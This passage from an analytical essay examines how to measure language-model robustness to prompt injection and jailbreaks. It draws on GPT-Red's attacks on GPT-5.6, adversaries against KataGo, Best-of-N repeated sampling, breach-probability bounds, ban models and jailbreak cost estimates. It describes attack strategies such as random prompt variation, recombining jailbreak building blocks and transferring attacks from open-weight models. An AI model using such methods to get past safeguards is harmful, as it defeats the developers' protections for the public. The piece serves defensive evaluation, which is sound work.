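The trial queries help even an attacker that hasn't been trained to attack. The comparison of sequential and independent queries at an equal budget used an ordinary model instructed to attack, so the advantage of querying sequentially came entirely from feedback. Training added to this advantage, since GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries.

The number of defenders also mattered. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

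Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a 2025 indirect prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. They caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it misses. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people broke every scenario that an automated search had failed to break, which supports that caution.

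### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, 0.05% of the attacker's individual attempts at direct prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the recreated competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, without the additional safeguards that surround a deployed model. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every human-written attack from the original competition.

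GPT-5.6 did worse on attacks and tasks that the researchers had held out of its training. They trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks on average. Grading errors account for some of the failures, but the model still resisted 99.95% of attacks in one test and little more than half in another, and the lower figure is the better guide to its worst case.

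None of these tests used an attacker that had trained against the finished model. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses during a test, but its weights stayed the same. Neither OpenAI's paper nor its announcement reports any further training of an attacker against GPT-5.6.

In one of Wallace and colleagues' experiments, they trained only the attacker and left the defender fixed. The attacker became better at beating that defender and worse at beating others. An attacker trained this way against GPT-5.6 might therefore find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

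The available results for later models don't settle the question either. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German IT company ctsd, reports that the model resists 99.99% of direct injections but fails in 8.5% of indirect scenarios. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol scores 99.99% on direct injections and 97.13% on indirect ones. Both reports are second-hand, and their tests of indirect injection may not be comparable. OpenAI says it checked Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with its latest internal attackers. This is better than reusing an old attacker, but a new attacker counts as fresh only if it trained against the finished Astra.

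### Go, where researchers did retrain the attacker

The board game Go has a longer record of this kind of contest. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program, an adversary, solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of their games, although amateur players could beat the adversary. It won by steering KataGo into positions with a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudged and then lost. Several other top Go programs had the same weakness.

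KataGo's developer then added positions of this type to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the improved version in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). It never lost to the original adversary, but when they trained that adversary further against it, the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, still using a slight variation of the ring attack. This further training took 8% as much compute as the defence. Another new adversary found a completely different weakness and won 91% of its games.

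Tseng and colleagues then ran a longer contest of nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new defender soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games. To test the ninth defender, they trained a new adversary that had not played the eight earlier defenders. It won 81% of games using a version of the ring attack, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

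These win rates depend on how far KataGo looks ahead, measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. The adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, won 42% of its games against the ninth defender even at 65,536 visits.

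A third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. At 65,536 visits, the new program lost 78% of games to an adversary that Tseng and colleagues had adapted to it, so the original type of network wasn't the cause of the weakness.

These win rates give lower bounds on exploitability, but a bound is useful only if the adversary wins more than half its games. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the game value is 0. An adversary that wins 81% of games then gains 0.62 per game on average, so the defender's exploitability is at least 0.62. One that wins 42% loses 0.16 per game on average, which gives no bound above zero. These adversaries play badly apart from their one attack, so an opponent who tried the same attack and played well whenever it failed would win more often.

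### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Like Timbers and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues look at how much training an attacker needs before it wins, which they call training-compute robustness. This can improve even if exploitability doesn't, because a defence may make a weakness harder to find without removing it.

By this measure, the nine rounds helped KataGo substantially only when it searched more. At 256 visits, the new adversary won over 60% of games after 500 days of processor time, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary's win rate stopped rising at 4%, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo.

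The 5% figure also overstates how hard defence was, because it compares the new adversary's training with all the training the defender ever had, including learning to play Go. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against them. The defenders needed relatively little computation to learn to resist a known attack, but this didn't protect them against the next variation.

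### The side that trained last

The results for Go and for GPT-5.6 are easier to compare when arranged by which side trained last.

| Attacker and defender | Trained last | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversary against 2022 KataGo | Attacker | 97% of games |
| Original adversary against the improved KataGo | Defender | 0% of games |
| Retrained adversary against the improved KataGo | Attacker | 92% of games |
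| Each adversary against the next defender, over nine rounds | Defender | Under 5% of games |
| New adversary against the ninth defender | Attacker | 81% of games |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 | Attacker | 84% of scenarios |
| GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 | Defender | Under 4% of attempts |

The figures come from different search budgets and counting methods, so only the pattern matters. In each of these cases, the side that trained last did well. GPT-5.6's low figures are what one would expect whether training had removed its weaknesses or only taught it to resist GPT-Red. This reading of the table is an inference, and no source makes the comparison.

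GPT-5.6 passed a harder test than the comparable Go defenders, because the Go adversaries repeated a learned strategy while GPT-Red could change an attack after it failed. GPT-5.6 also did fairly well on kinds of tasks it hadn't trained on.

### Is Go a fair comparison?

A supporter of GPT-Red could reply that the Go programs had too little variety in their training. Tseng and colleagues suspect this too, because a program that mostly plays itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. The adversaries in their nine rounds also all used some version of the ring attack. GPT-Red trained on many kinds of task against many defenders.

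However, this variety was in the attacker's opponents, and it helps GPT-5.6 only if it led to more varied attacks. It probably did, since Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sorted attacks by tactic. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while an attacker whose defender was also learning used no tactic for more than 30%. But these studies measure the variety of the attacks that an attacker found, not how many other kinds exist.

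GPT-Red was also trained with far more computation, which makes it a better training partner but doesn't determine how much computation a fresh attacker would need. A fresh attacker could start from GPT-Red itself, much as the Go adversary that rose from 0% to 92% started from an older adversary. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders would have to start further back. But the adversary that beat the ninth Go defender at 512 visits also started further back, from an early version of the original.

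The best reply is that a language model may be able to learn a general rule. A Go program has to find a good move in every position, but a model that always ignored instructions in untrusted text would resist injections it had never seen. GPT-5.6's results on the human-written attacks and the held-back coding tasks suggest that it has partly learned such a rule. But KataGo also had a simple rule to learn. Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, yet KataGo didn't learn to do so reliably even after training on many examples. Go should also be the easier case, as Tseng and colleagues argue, because there are few legal moves and a program doesn't have to trade safety against usefulness.

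There is some evidence on how far GPT-5.6's resistance extends. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training in jailbreaks and in multi-message attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on versions released that August, shows that the new models performed about as well as recent predecessors on a test of multi-message jailbreaks. On a separate test of known prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000, but one of the three earlier models had also scored 1.000 and the other two 0.998, so that test could hardly show any improvement.

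GPT-5.6 therefore improved greatly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red had practised most, and there is no sign of a similar improvement against jailbreaks. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings and describes the jailbreak results as directional. But it fits the Go results better than it fits the idea that training on some attacks gives general protection. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been trained on examples of attacks, and poker programs can become more exploitable while improving in the simplified game they train on.

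GPT-Red's training probably made prompt injection take considerably more effort, though nobody has measured how much more. It is still unknown whether the training also lowered the best possible attacker's success rate.

### The experiment that would decide it

OpenAI, or an outside group with enough access, could learn much more by repeating the Go experiment. The researchers would freeze the finished defender with all its safeguards and train several attackers against it. One would start from GPT-Red, and the others from ordinary models, using different search methods. The tests would use tasks that neither side had trained on, with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed level of reasoning for the defender, and people would check the breaches. The researchers would also run the same procedure against GPT-5.1, which was not trained on attacks from strong automated attackers like GPT-Red.

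The result would be a curve for each defender, showing how often attacks succeed as the attacker's training increases. If the new model's curve rose to the level of the old one after a few percent of the training GPT-Red received, the outcome would match KataGo's. If it reached that level only after, say, ten times as much training as the old model required, the worst case would be no better, but attackers would need more training to reach it. If it levelled off well below the old model's curve for every type of attacker, that would be good evidence that the worst case had improved, though a better attacker could still overturn that conclusion.

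OpenAI may already have some of the data for jailbreaks. It reports that its work on GPT-5.6 included over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many harmful requests. That figure measures effort, and a record of what the searches found at each stage would help readers judge robustness.

Repeating the experiment after each new round of training would also test whether the cycle OpenAI hopes for works, in which stronger attackers lead to more robust models, which in turn lead to stronger attackers. If it does, each new defender should take more computing power to break than the one before, and the amount needed should grow faster than the amount available to attackers.

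## Average loss or a single breach

Even a nearly perfect poker program such as Cepheus often loses individual hands, but its average result over many hands decides whether it comes out ahead. Exploitability is also an average, so it suits poker better than it suits some attacks on AI models. An attacker who wants one password, or one set of dangerous instructions, succeeds as soon as a single attempt works, however many failed before it.

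The proof assumes that losses add up across matches, which is not true under this goal. The bound on the average loss still holds, but it no longer limits what the defender is worried about.

### The bound for an attacker who needs one success

A similar argument gives a bound for this goal. Suppose a memoryless defender faces k attempts, and let p be the breach probability of the best possible single attempt. If every attempt so far has failed, the attacker can use those failures to choose the next one, but whatever they choose is still a strategy for one match. It therefore fails with probability at least 1 − p. Multiplying over k attempts gives

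probability of no breach in k attempts ≥ (1 − p)^k

probability of at least one breach ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker who knows the best attempt and keeps repeating it reaches this limit exactly. Applying the limit to a language model is again an inference, and it requires that the model be frozen and have no memory between attempts.

The bound still holds, but it approaches 1 for any p above zero, including p = 0.05%, the rate at which GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

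| Attempts | Most breaches to expect | Highest chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | Over 99.99% |

The average loss is 0.05% per attempt in every row. When the expected number of breaches is well below one, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one breach, so it makes little difference which of the two a developer uses. They begin to differ noticeably at around 1,000 attempts.

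At higher failure rates, a breach becomes likely within far fewer attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's average failure rate as 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. If every attempt had that chance of success, 18 attempts would give roughly even odds of a breach. A developer who wanted at most a 1% chance of any breach in a million attempts would need p to be about one in 100 million.

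### Where the failures are

Both of those rates are averages over many attacks and tasks, whereas p is the success rate of the single best attempt. Suppose a model handles 2,000 tasks and attacks succeed 0.05% of the time on average. That could mean every attempt on every task has a 0.05% chance of success, or that attacks always succeed on one task and never on the other 1,999.

In the second case, an attacker stuck with one randomly chosen task has a 0.05% chance of having drawn the weak one, and repeated attempts don't change that. An attacker who can try each task once is certain to find a breach, while in the first case the chance is 63%. One who already knows the weak task needs only one attempt. The average is the same in both cases, but p is 0.05% in the first and 100% in the second.

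Putting an average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of at least one success. If attempts succeed independently with fixed probabilities, the formula gives an upper bound on that chance for k attempts at one randomly chosen task, and a lower bound for one attempt at each of k different tasks with that average rate.

Real failures do cluster. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 25 of its 315 battles, and nine of those losses came from one of the 21 tasks, keeping a password secret. In 60 more battles per defender on that task, Opus lost 30, GPT-5.4 lost six and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost three. On a task about judging a submitted paper, Gemini lost 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost one and Opus lost none. Opus had the lowest overall loss rate of the three, but it would have been the worst choice for guarding a password.

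A defence can also lower the average loss without fixing the weakness an attacker wants to use. Jain and colleagues gave the defenders an extra paragraph of instructions about which parts of the material to trust. Across six tasks, losses fell from 110 of 270 battles to 70. They fell to zero on two of the tasks but stayed at 18 of 45 on the password task.

### Why the last requests take so long

Most attack success rates at large numbers of attempts measure the share of harmful requests in a set on which an attacker has succeeded at least once. To predict that share, researchers need to know how the chance of success varies across requests.

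Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Let θ be a given attacker's chance of success per attempt on a request. The density of θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1), where α and β set the shape. A request survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over all requests gives

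share unbroken after N attempts = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the integral of θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1) from 0 to 1. The calculation is short because multiplying the density by (1 − θ)^N only changes β to β + N. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, the ratio for large N is approximately

share unbroken ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

This is a power law. Ten times as many attempts divides the unbroken share by 10^α, so a small α means slow progress. (At one point Feng and colleagues describe a small α as making risk grow quickly, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

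The survival probability of each individual request falls exponentially, much faster than the power law for the whole set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After N attempts, an attacker has broken most of the easy requests, those with θ well above 1/N, but few of those with θ well below it. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many requests have a θ close to zero. They prove that the power law appears if the density of θ near zero follows a power of θ, and that under mild conditions it appears only then.

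The next table applies this to three sets of requests with the same average success rate of 0.05% per attempt. It shows the share of requests broken at least once. In the middle column, α is 0.5 and β is 999.5.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.05% | Beta distribution | One request in 2,000 always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 29% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 70% | 0.05% |
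| 100,000 | Over 99.99% | 90% | 0.05% |

A developer who knew only the single-attempt rate couldn't tell these three models apart.

### What repeated sampling achieved

In the experiment that drew attention to this pattern, Hughes, Price and colleagues (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024) took 159 harmful requests and sent a model up to 10,000 random variations of each, stopping at the first success. The variations did not depend on the results of earlier attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of requests. With 100 variations the share rose to 41%, and with 10,000 to 78%. Against GPT-4o, 10,000 variations succeeded on 89% of requests. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand.

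They also found that a power law fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the share of requests broken after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and confirmed that individual requests followed the exponential curve. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not fit the power law because every request broke within the allowed attempts, leaving no group of very hard requests.

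Later work tries to make such predictions from less data. Feng and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the success counts for all requests together, which allows for small chances of success that the test missed. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N, predicts that any request that survived the test will never break. They tested three attack methods on two models, with two automated graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share broken after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

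Their data also show that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than a trained attacker on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. A developer who tested only one attempt per request would have wrongly concluded that the trained attacker was the greater threat.

Fitting a straight line to a power law also has problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the law may hold only beyond the number of attempts tested. The points on the curve also aren't independent, because they come from the same samples. Their method fits a Beta distribution too, and uses more of the test's attempts on the hardest requests, which determine the curve's shape at larger numbers of attempts.

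The newest study, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), casts doubt on a fixed power law. Biroli attacked small open-weight models with 400 harmful requests, using up to 10,000 variations of each request for two of the models. Under a fixed power law, the exponent would settle at a constant α, but it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. A log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests with a chance of success extremely close to zero, fitted better. When extrapolated from 100 variations to 10,000, its estimate of the share of requests still unbroken was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta distribution's was off by 1.7 for one model and 1.9 for the other.

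If Biroli is right, forecasts based on the Beta distribution will tend to understate the risk at very large numbers of attempts. However, any set of 400 requests has a single hardest one, and once the others have broken, the curve describes only that request, so we can't tell from such data what happens beyond that point.

#### Repeated grading errors

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make mistakes. By the same formula as before, a grader that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless replies has a 39% chance of reporting at least one false breach in 1,000 attempts. Biroli scored the same replies with two automated graders, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. In a manual check, only 14% of the replies flagged by the first grader were harmful, compared with 79% for the second.

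*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests many times appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the grader checked only for refusal phrases. The figure fell to 50% with a stricter grader and 42% in an informal manual review. Even at 42%, a refusal on one attempt is weak evidence that the model will refuse on the next.

### Forecasting the first failure

The power law describes how long a model withstands attacks using the hardest requests, but a developer worried about a single breach needs to know how soon the easiest request will succeed. Testing alone provides little reassurance about this. If n independent attempts produce no breach, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100 million, a tester would need about 300 million attempts without a breach, and the result would apply only to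 the attacker they used.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from small tests. They use the fact that a model which refuses a query may still have a small probability of giving the harmful answer, and that researchers can measure this probability without waiting for the answer to appear. For n different queries with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

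1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher ones. The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends the line to the size of the deployment.

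The researchers tested this with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of the chance of at least one failure were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

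These forecasts can warn of a risk that a test with no failures would miss, but they are too imprecise to certify that a risk is below one in 100 million. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular sentence, even though many other answers would have been just as harmful. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecast of the highest probability was typically off by a factor of only 1.5.

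The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their method for the same reason. An attacker who learns doesn't have a fixed chance of success per attempt, so a forecast fitted to independent attempts would have been too low for the attackers that received feedback in Wallace and colleagues' experiment. The limit 1 − (1 − p)^k covers adaptive attackers, but p is the best possible attempt's success rate, which none of these methods estimates.

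### Randomising gives a persistent attacker more draws

In many games, a player has to randomise to avoid being predictable. In matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin guarantees an average payoff of 0 but still loses half the rounds on average. If a single loss ended the game, the player would have a 99.9% chance of losing within ten rounds.

A defender that randomises has the same problem. Suppose a developer has two filters, each missing one kind of attack that the other catches, and can run only one per attempt. If the attacker knows which filter is running, they succeed every time. Choosing a filter at random before each attempt cuts the success rate to 50%, which is the lowest average the developer can guarantee. But over ten attempts, the attacker still has a 99.9% chance of at least one breach.

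The developer could instead choose one filter at random, keep using it, and keep the choice secret. An attacker who knows only one kind of attack would then have a 50% chance of success however often they tried, because an attack that failed once would keep failing. An attacker who knows both kinds would succeed by the second attempt, whereas choosing a filter afresh for each attempt would limit their chance of success to 75% after two attempts. Choosing afresh therefore helps at first against an attacker who knows both kinds, but makes things worse against a persistent attacker who knows only one. Running both filters every time would stop both attackers, if the developer had the resources to do so.

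Language models usually randomise without any such plan, because they choose their words partly at random. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated draws help an attacker only if they are different attempts, and that the difference must come from the attack or from a random target or defence. Hughes and colleagues tested both sources. When the models always chose their most probable words, sending an unaltered text request up to 500 times achieved little more than sending it once. With random word choice, repetition helped, but varying the request as well succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as repetition alone on the strongest model from each company.

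Removing the randomness from a model would therefore take away only one of the attacker's two sources of variety. It would also help the attacker, because an attack that worked once would then work every time on an unchanged model. In the same experiments, successful inputs worked again only about 20% of the time.

### Harms that add up and harms that don't

Suppose each breach lets an attacker commit a $100 fraud. At p = 0.05%, a million attempts would cost the victims at most $50,000 on average. Exploitability is the right measure here because the expected loss is proportional to it.

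If the first breach releases a master password, later breaches cause no further loss. Halving p to 0.025% would then lower the highest chance of a breach over 1,000 attempts from 39% to 22%, but over 10,000 attempts only from 99.3% to 92%. Against a sufficiently persistent attacker, even a large reduction in p can do little more than delay the first breach.

Some harms fall between these two cases. If a model holds the records of many customers, each new customer exposed adds to the damage, but leaking the same record twice adds little.

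| How the harm grows | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| With every breach | Small frauds | Exploitability multiplied by the number of attempts |
| Only with the first breach | A master password, or instructions for a weapon | 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p taken from the weakest task |
| With each new target | Customers' records | Share of targets breached at least once |

The right value of k also depends on the harm. If an attack can reach only one person's account, k is the number of attempts on that account, but if any attacker could publish what they obtain, it is the total across all attackers worldwide. At p = 0.05%, a limit of 100 attempts per user would keep each user's chance of a breach below 5%, but 100 users who each reached that limit would make 10,000 attempts in total.

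## Whether attackers can keep trying: cost, detection and repair

Ten thousand attempts take time and money, and a developer may notice them well before the last one. Exploitability leaves this out because it assumes an attacker who already has the best attack. If finding the worst case is slow, expensive or conspicuous enough, its severity may hardly matter.

### Security as effort

Passwords are the strongest example for this view. Suppose the assistant that guards a file with a four-digit code used a twelve-digit code instead. Its exploitability against an attacker who knows the code would still be 1. But an attacker who had to guess would need 500 billion tries on average instead of 5,000, which would take nearly 1,400 years at a million a day. Only the twelve-digit version is safe in practice, even though both have the same exploitability.

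A better measure for this purpose is a curve, L(b), the highest success rate per attempt that any attacker can reach with a budget of b for finding a way in. L never falls as b grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can leave some of it unspent. Against a fixed, memoryless defender, L never exceeds exploitability, and approaches it once the budget is large enough to find a best response. In poker and Go, researchers have measured how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, which is a point on the same curve.

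Passwords are an imperfect comparison because whoever sets one can count the possibilities, while nobody can list the inputs that would breach a language model. Researchers can only attack the model and record what they spent. A success at cost b sets an upper limit on the cost of a breach but no lower limit, since a better attacker might have spent less.

### What a ban is worth

Detection can be put into a simple model, which is this text's own illustration. Each attempt breaches the defender with probability p. If it fails, the developer bans the account with probability d. Let q be the chance of a breach before the ban. After an attempt that leads to neither, the attacker is back where they started, so

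q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q

and therefore

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

An attacker with n accounts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses invented ban rates and p = 0.05%, the rate at which GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Chance of a ban after a failed attempt | Breach with one account | Breach with 50 accounts | Average number of accounts needed |
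|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | Over 99.99% | 3 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 91% | 21 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% | 201 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4.9% | About 1,000 |

The attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average in every row, because bans change how many accounts those attempts use up but don't change p. If an account costs $20 and an attempt costs one cent, the first breach costs about $440 on average at a 1% ban rate and about $4,000 at 10%. A fraudster who stood to gain $100 once would not pay either amount, but someone who wanted instructions for a weapon might readily pay both.

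Developers can't raise d freely, because some harmless users look like attackers. If a service had a million harmless users and wrongly banned one in a thousand, it would lose 1,000 customers.

The model also leaves out anything attackers learn on one account and use on the next. Suppose p is 0.05% on the first account and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each new one. At a 1% ban rate, ten accounts then give a 91% chance of a breach, compared with 39% if p stays fixed. Without learning, it took 50 accounts to reach 91%. However, a developer who links accounts by their payment details might ban all ten together.

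A bigger omission is that an attacker can practise on a copy of another model, where nobody is watching, and use only the finished attack on the guarded service. A guest on *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop podcast episode, described jailbreaks found on small models with public weights that also worked on leading commercial systems. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, successful attacks transferred to other defenders 12% of the time. If an attacker had a supply of attacks, each with an independent 12% chance of success, a single account would have a 93% chance of a breach before a ban at a 1% ban rate, and a 58% chance at 10%. Only the 50% ban rate would keep the chance below 25%.

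Some defenders go further than banning attackers and try to waste their time. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records suspicious messages, slows its replies, and gives harmless decoy answers that look like progress. Across several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system cut attack success by an average of 69% relative to other defences and nearly tripled the text attackers had to process.

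The decoys may matter more than the tripled cost, because text is cheap to generate. An attacker who can't tell a breach from a decoy loses the feedback that makes adaptive attacks much stronger than blind repetition. But Li and colleagues drew their attacks from a dataset of 5,200 samples built to simulate escalating attempts. An attacker who knew about the decoys could check verifiable answers against another source.

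### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the few measurements of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse about biological misuse. This took ten minutes for one leading system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours for another released six months later, which required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

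That roughly fortyfold increase is real progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend, and seven hours is one working day. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer, but a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert shares. By the time of the report, UK AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined.

Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the same testing programme, gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

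A successful jailbreak is less valuable to an attacker if it makes the model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and five standard tests. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The strongest jailbreak they tested evaded the separate filters almost every time and barely reduced the models' performance. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe.

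### The price in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, had a program recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The estimate assumes that the attacker uses the same tools.

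| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every domain tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over about $14,000 if one exists |

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the $14,000, unlike the other figures, as a statistical lower bound on the cost of random search over the pool of building blocks. If n random candidates all fail, the 3/n limit for tests without a breach implies that finding a working one should take at least n/3 candidates on average. An attacker who doesn't search at random, or who knows a building block outside the pool, could pay much less.

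FAR.AI likewise describes its headline prices as those of a low-effort attacker, and its researchers held some attacks back. For some models, expert guidance increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is therefore good evidence that Fable 5 and Sol are far harder to break than Grok 4.5 by this method, but it gives little indication of what a specialist would have to spend.

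If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, so the price that matters to the public is the lowest among models capable of doing the harm. If Grok 4.5 could do what the attacker wanted, that price was $58, however well the other companies had protected their models.

In May, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights. They report in *Security Stress Test* that it refused every harmful request they made directly, but that three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The attacks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Someone had already posted the 15-minute attack on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one unchanged.

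The results were similar for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers applied the same attack to every request. Both models' budget curves start near zero and rise almost to 1 within an attacker's first afternoon.

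### OpenAI's case for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that an attacker who completes one will meet another barrier at the next. It doesn't claim that the model is impossible to jailbreak. The model's training is the first barrier. In the two larger versions, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can stop an answer partway. Other systems scan certain conversations for unsafe outputs and look across conversations for patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single exchange. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities for users it trusts.

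How much the chain helps depends heavily on whether an attacker can retry after a failure. Suppose severe harm takes four steps, and an attempt at each succeeds 20% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no such calculation.) An attacker with one attempt at each step completes the chain 0.16% of the time. An attacker who can try each step up to 20 times completes it 95% of the time, so the barriers mostly just delay the attack.

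If each failure has a 10% chance of leading to a ban that destroys all progress, the attacker gets past one step with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, and past all four with probability 26%. At a 50% ban rate, the probability of getting past all four falls to 1.2%. Systems that monitor activity across conversations are therefore probably more useful than another barrier that an attacker can retry without anyone noticing.

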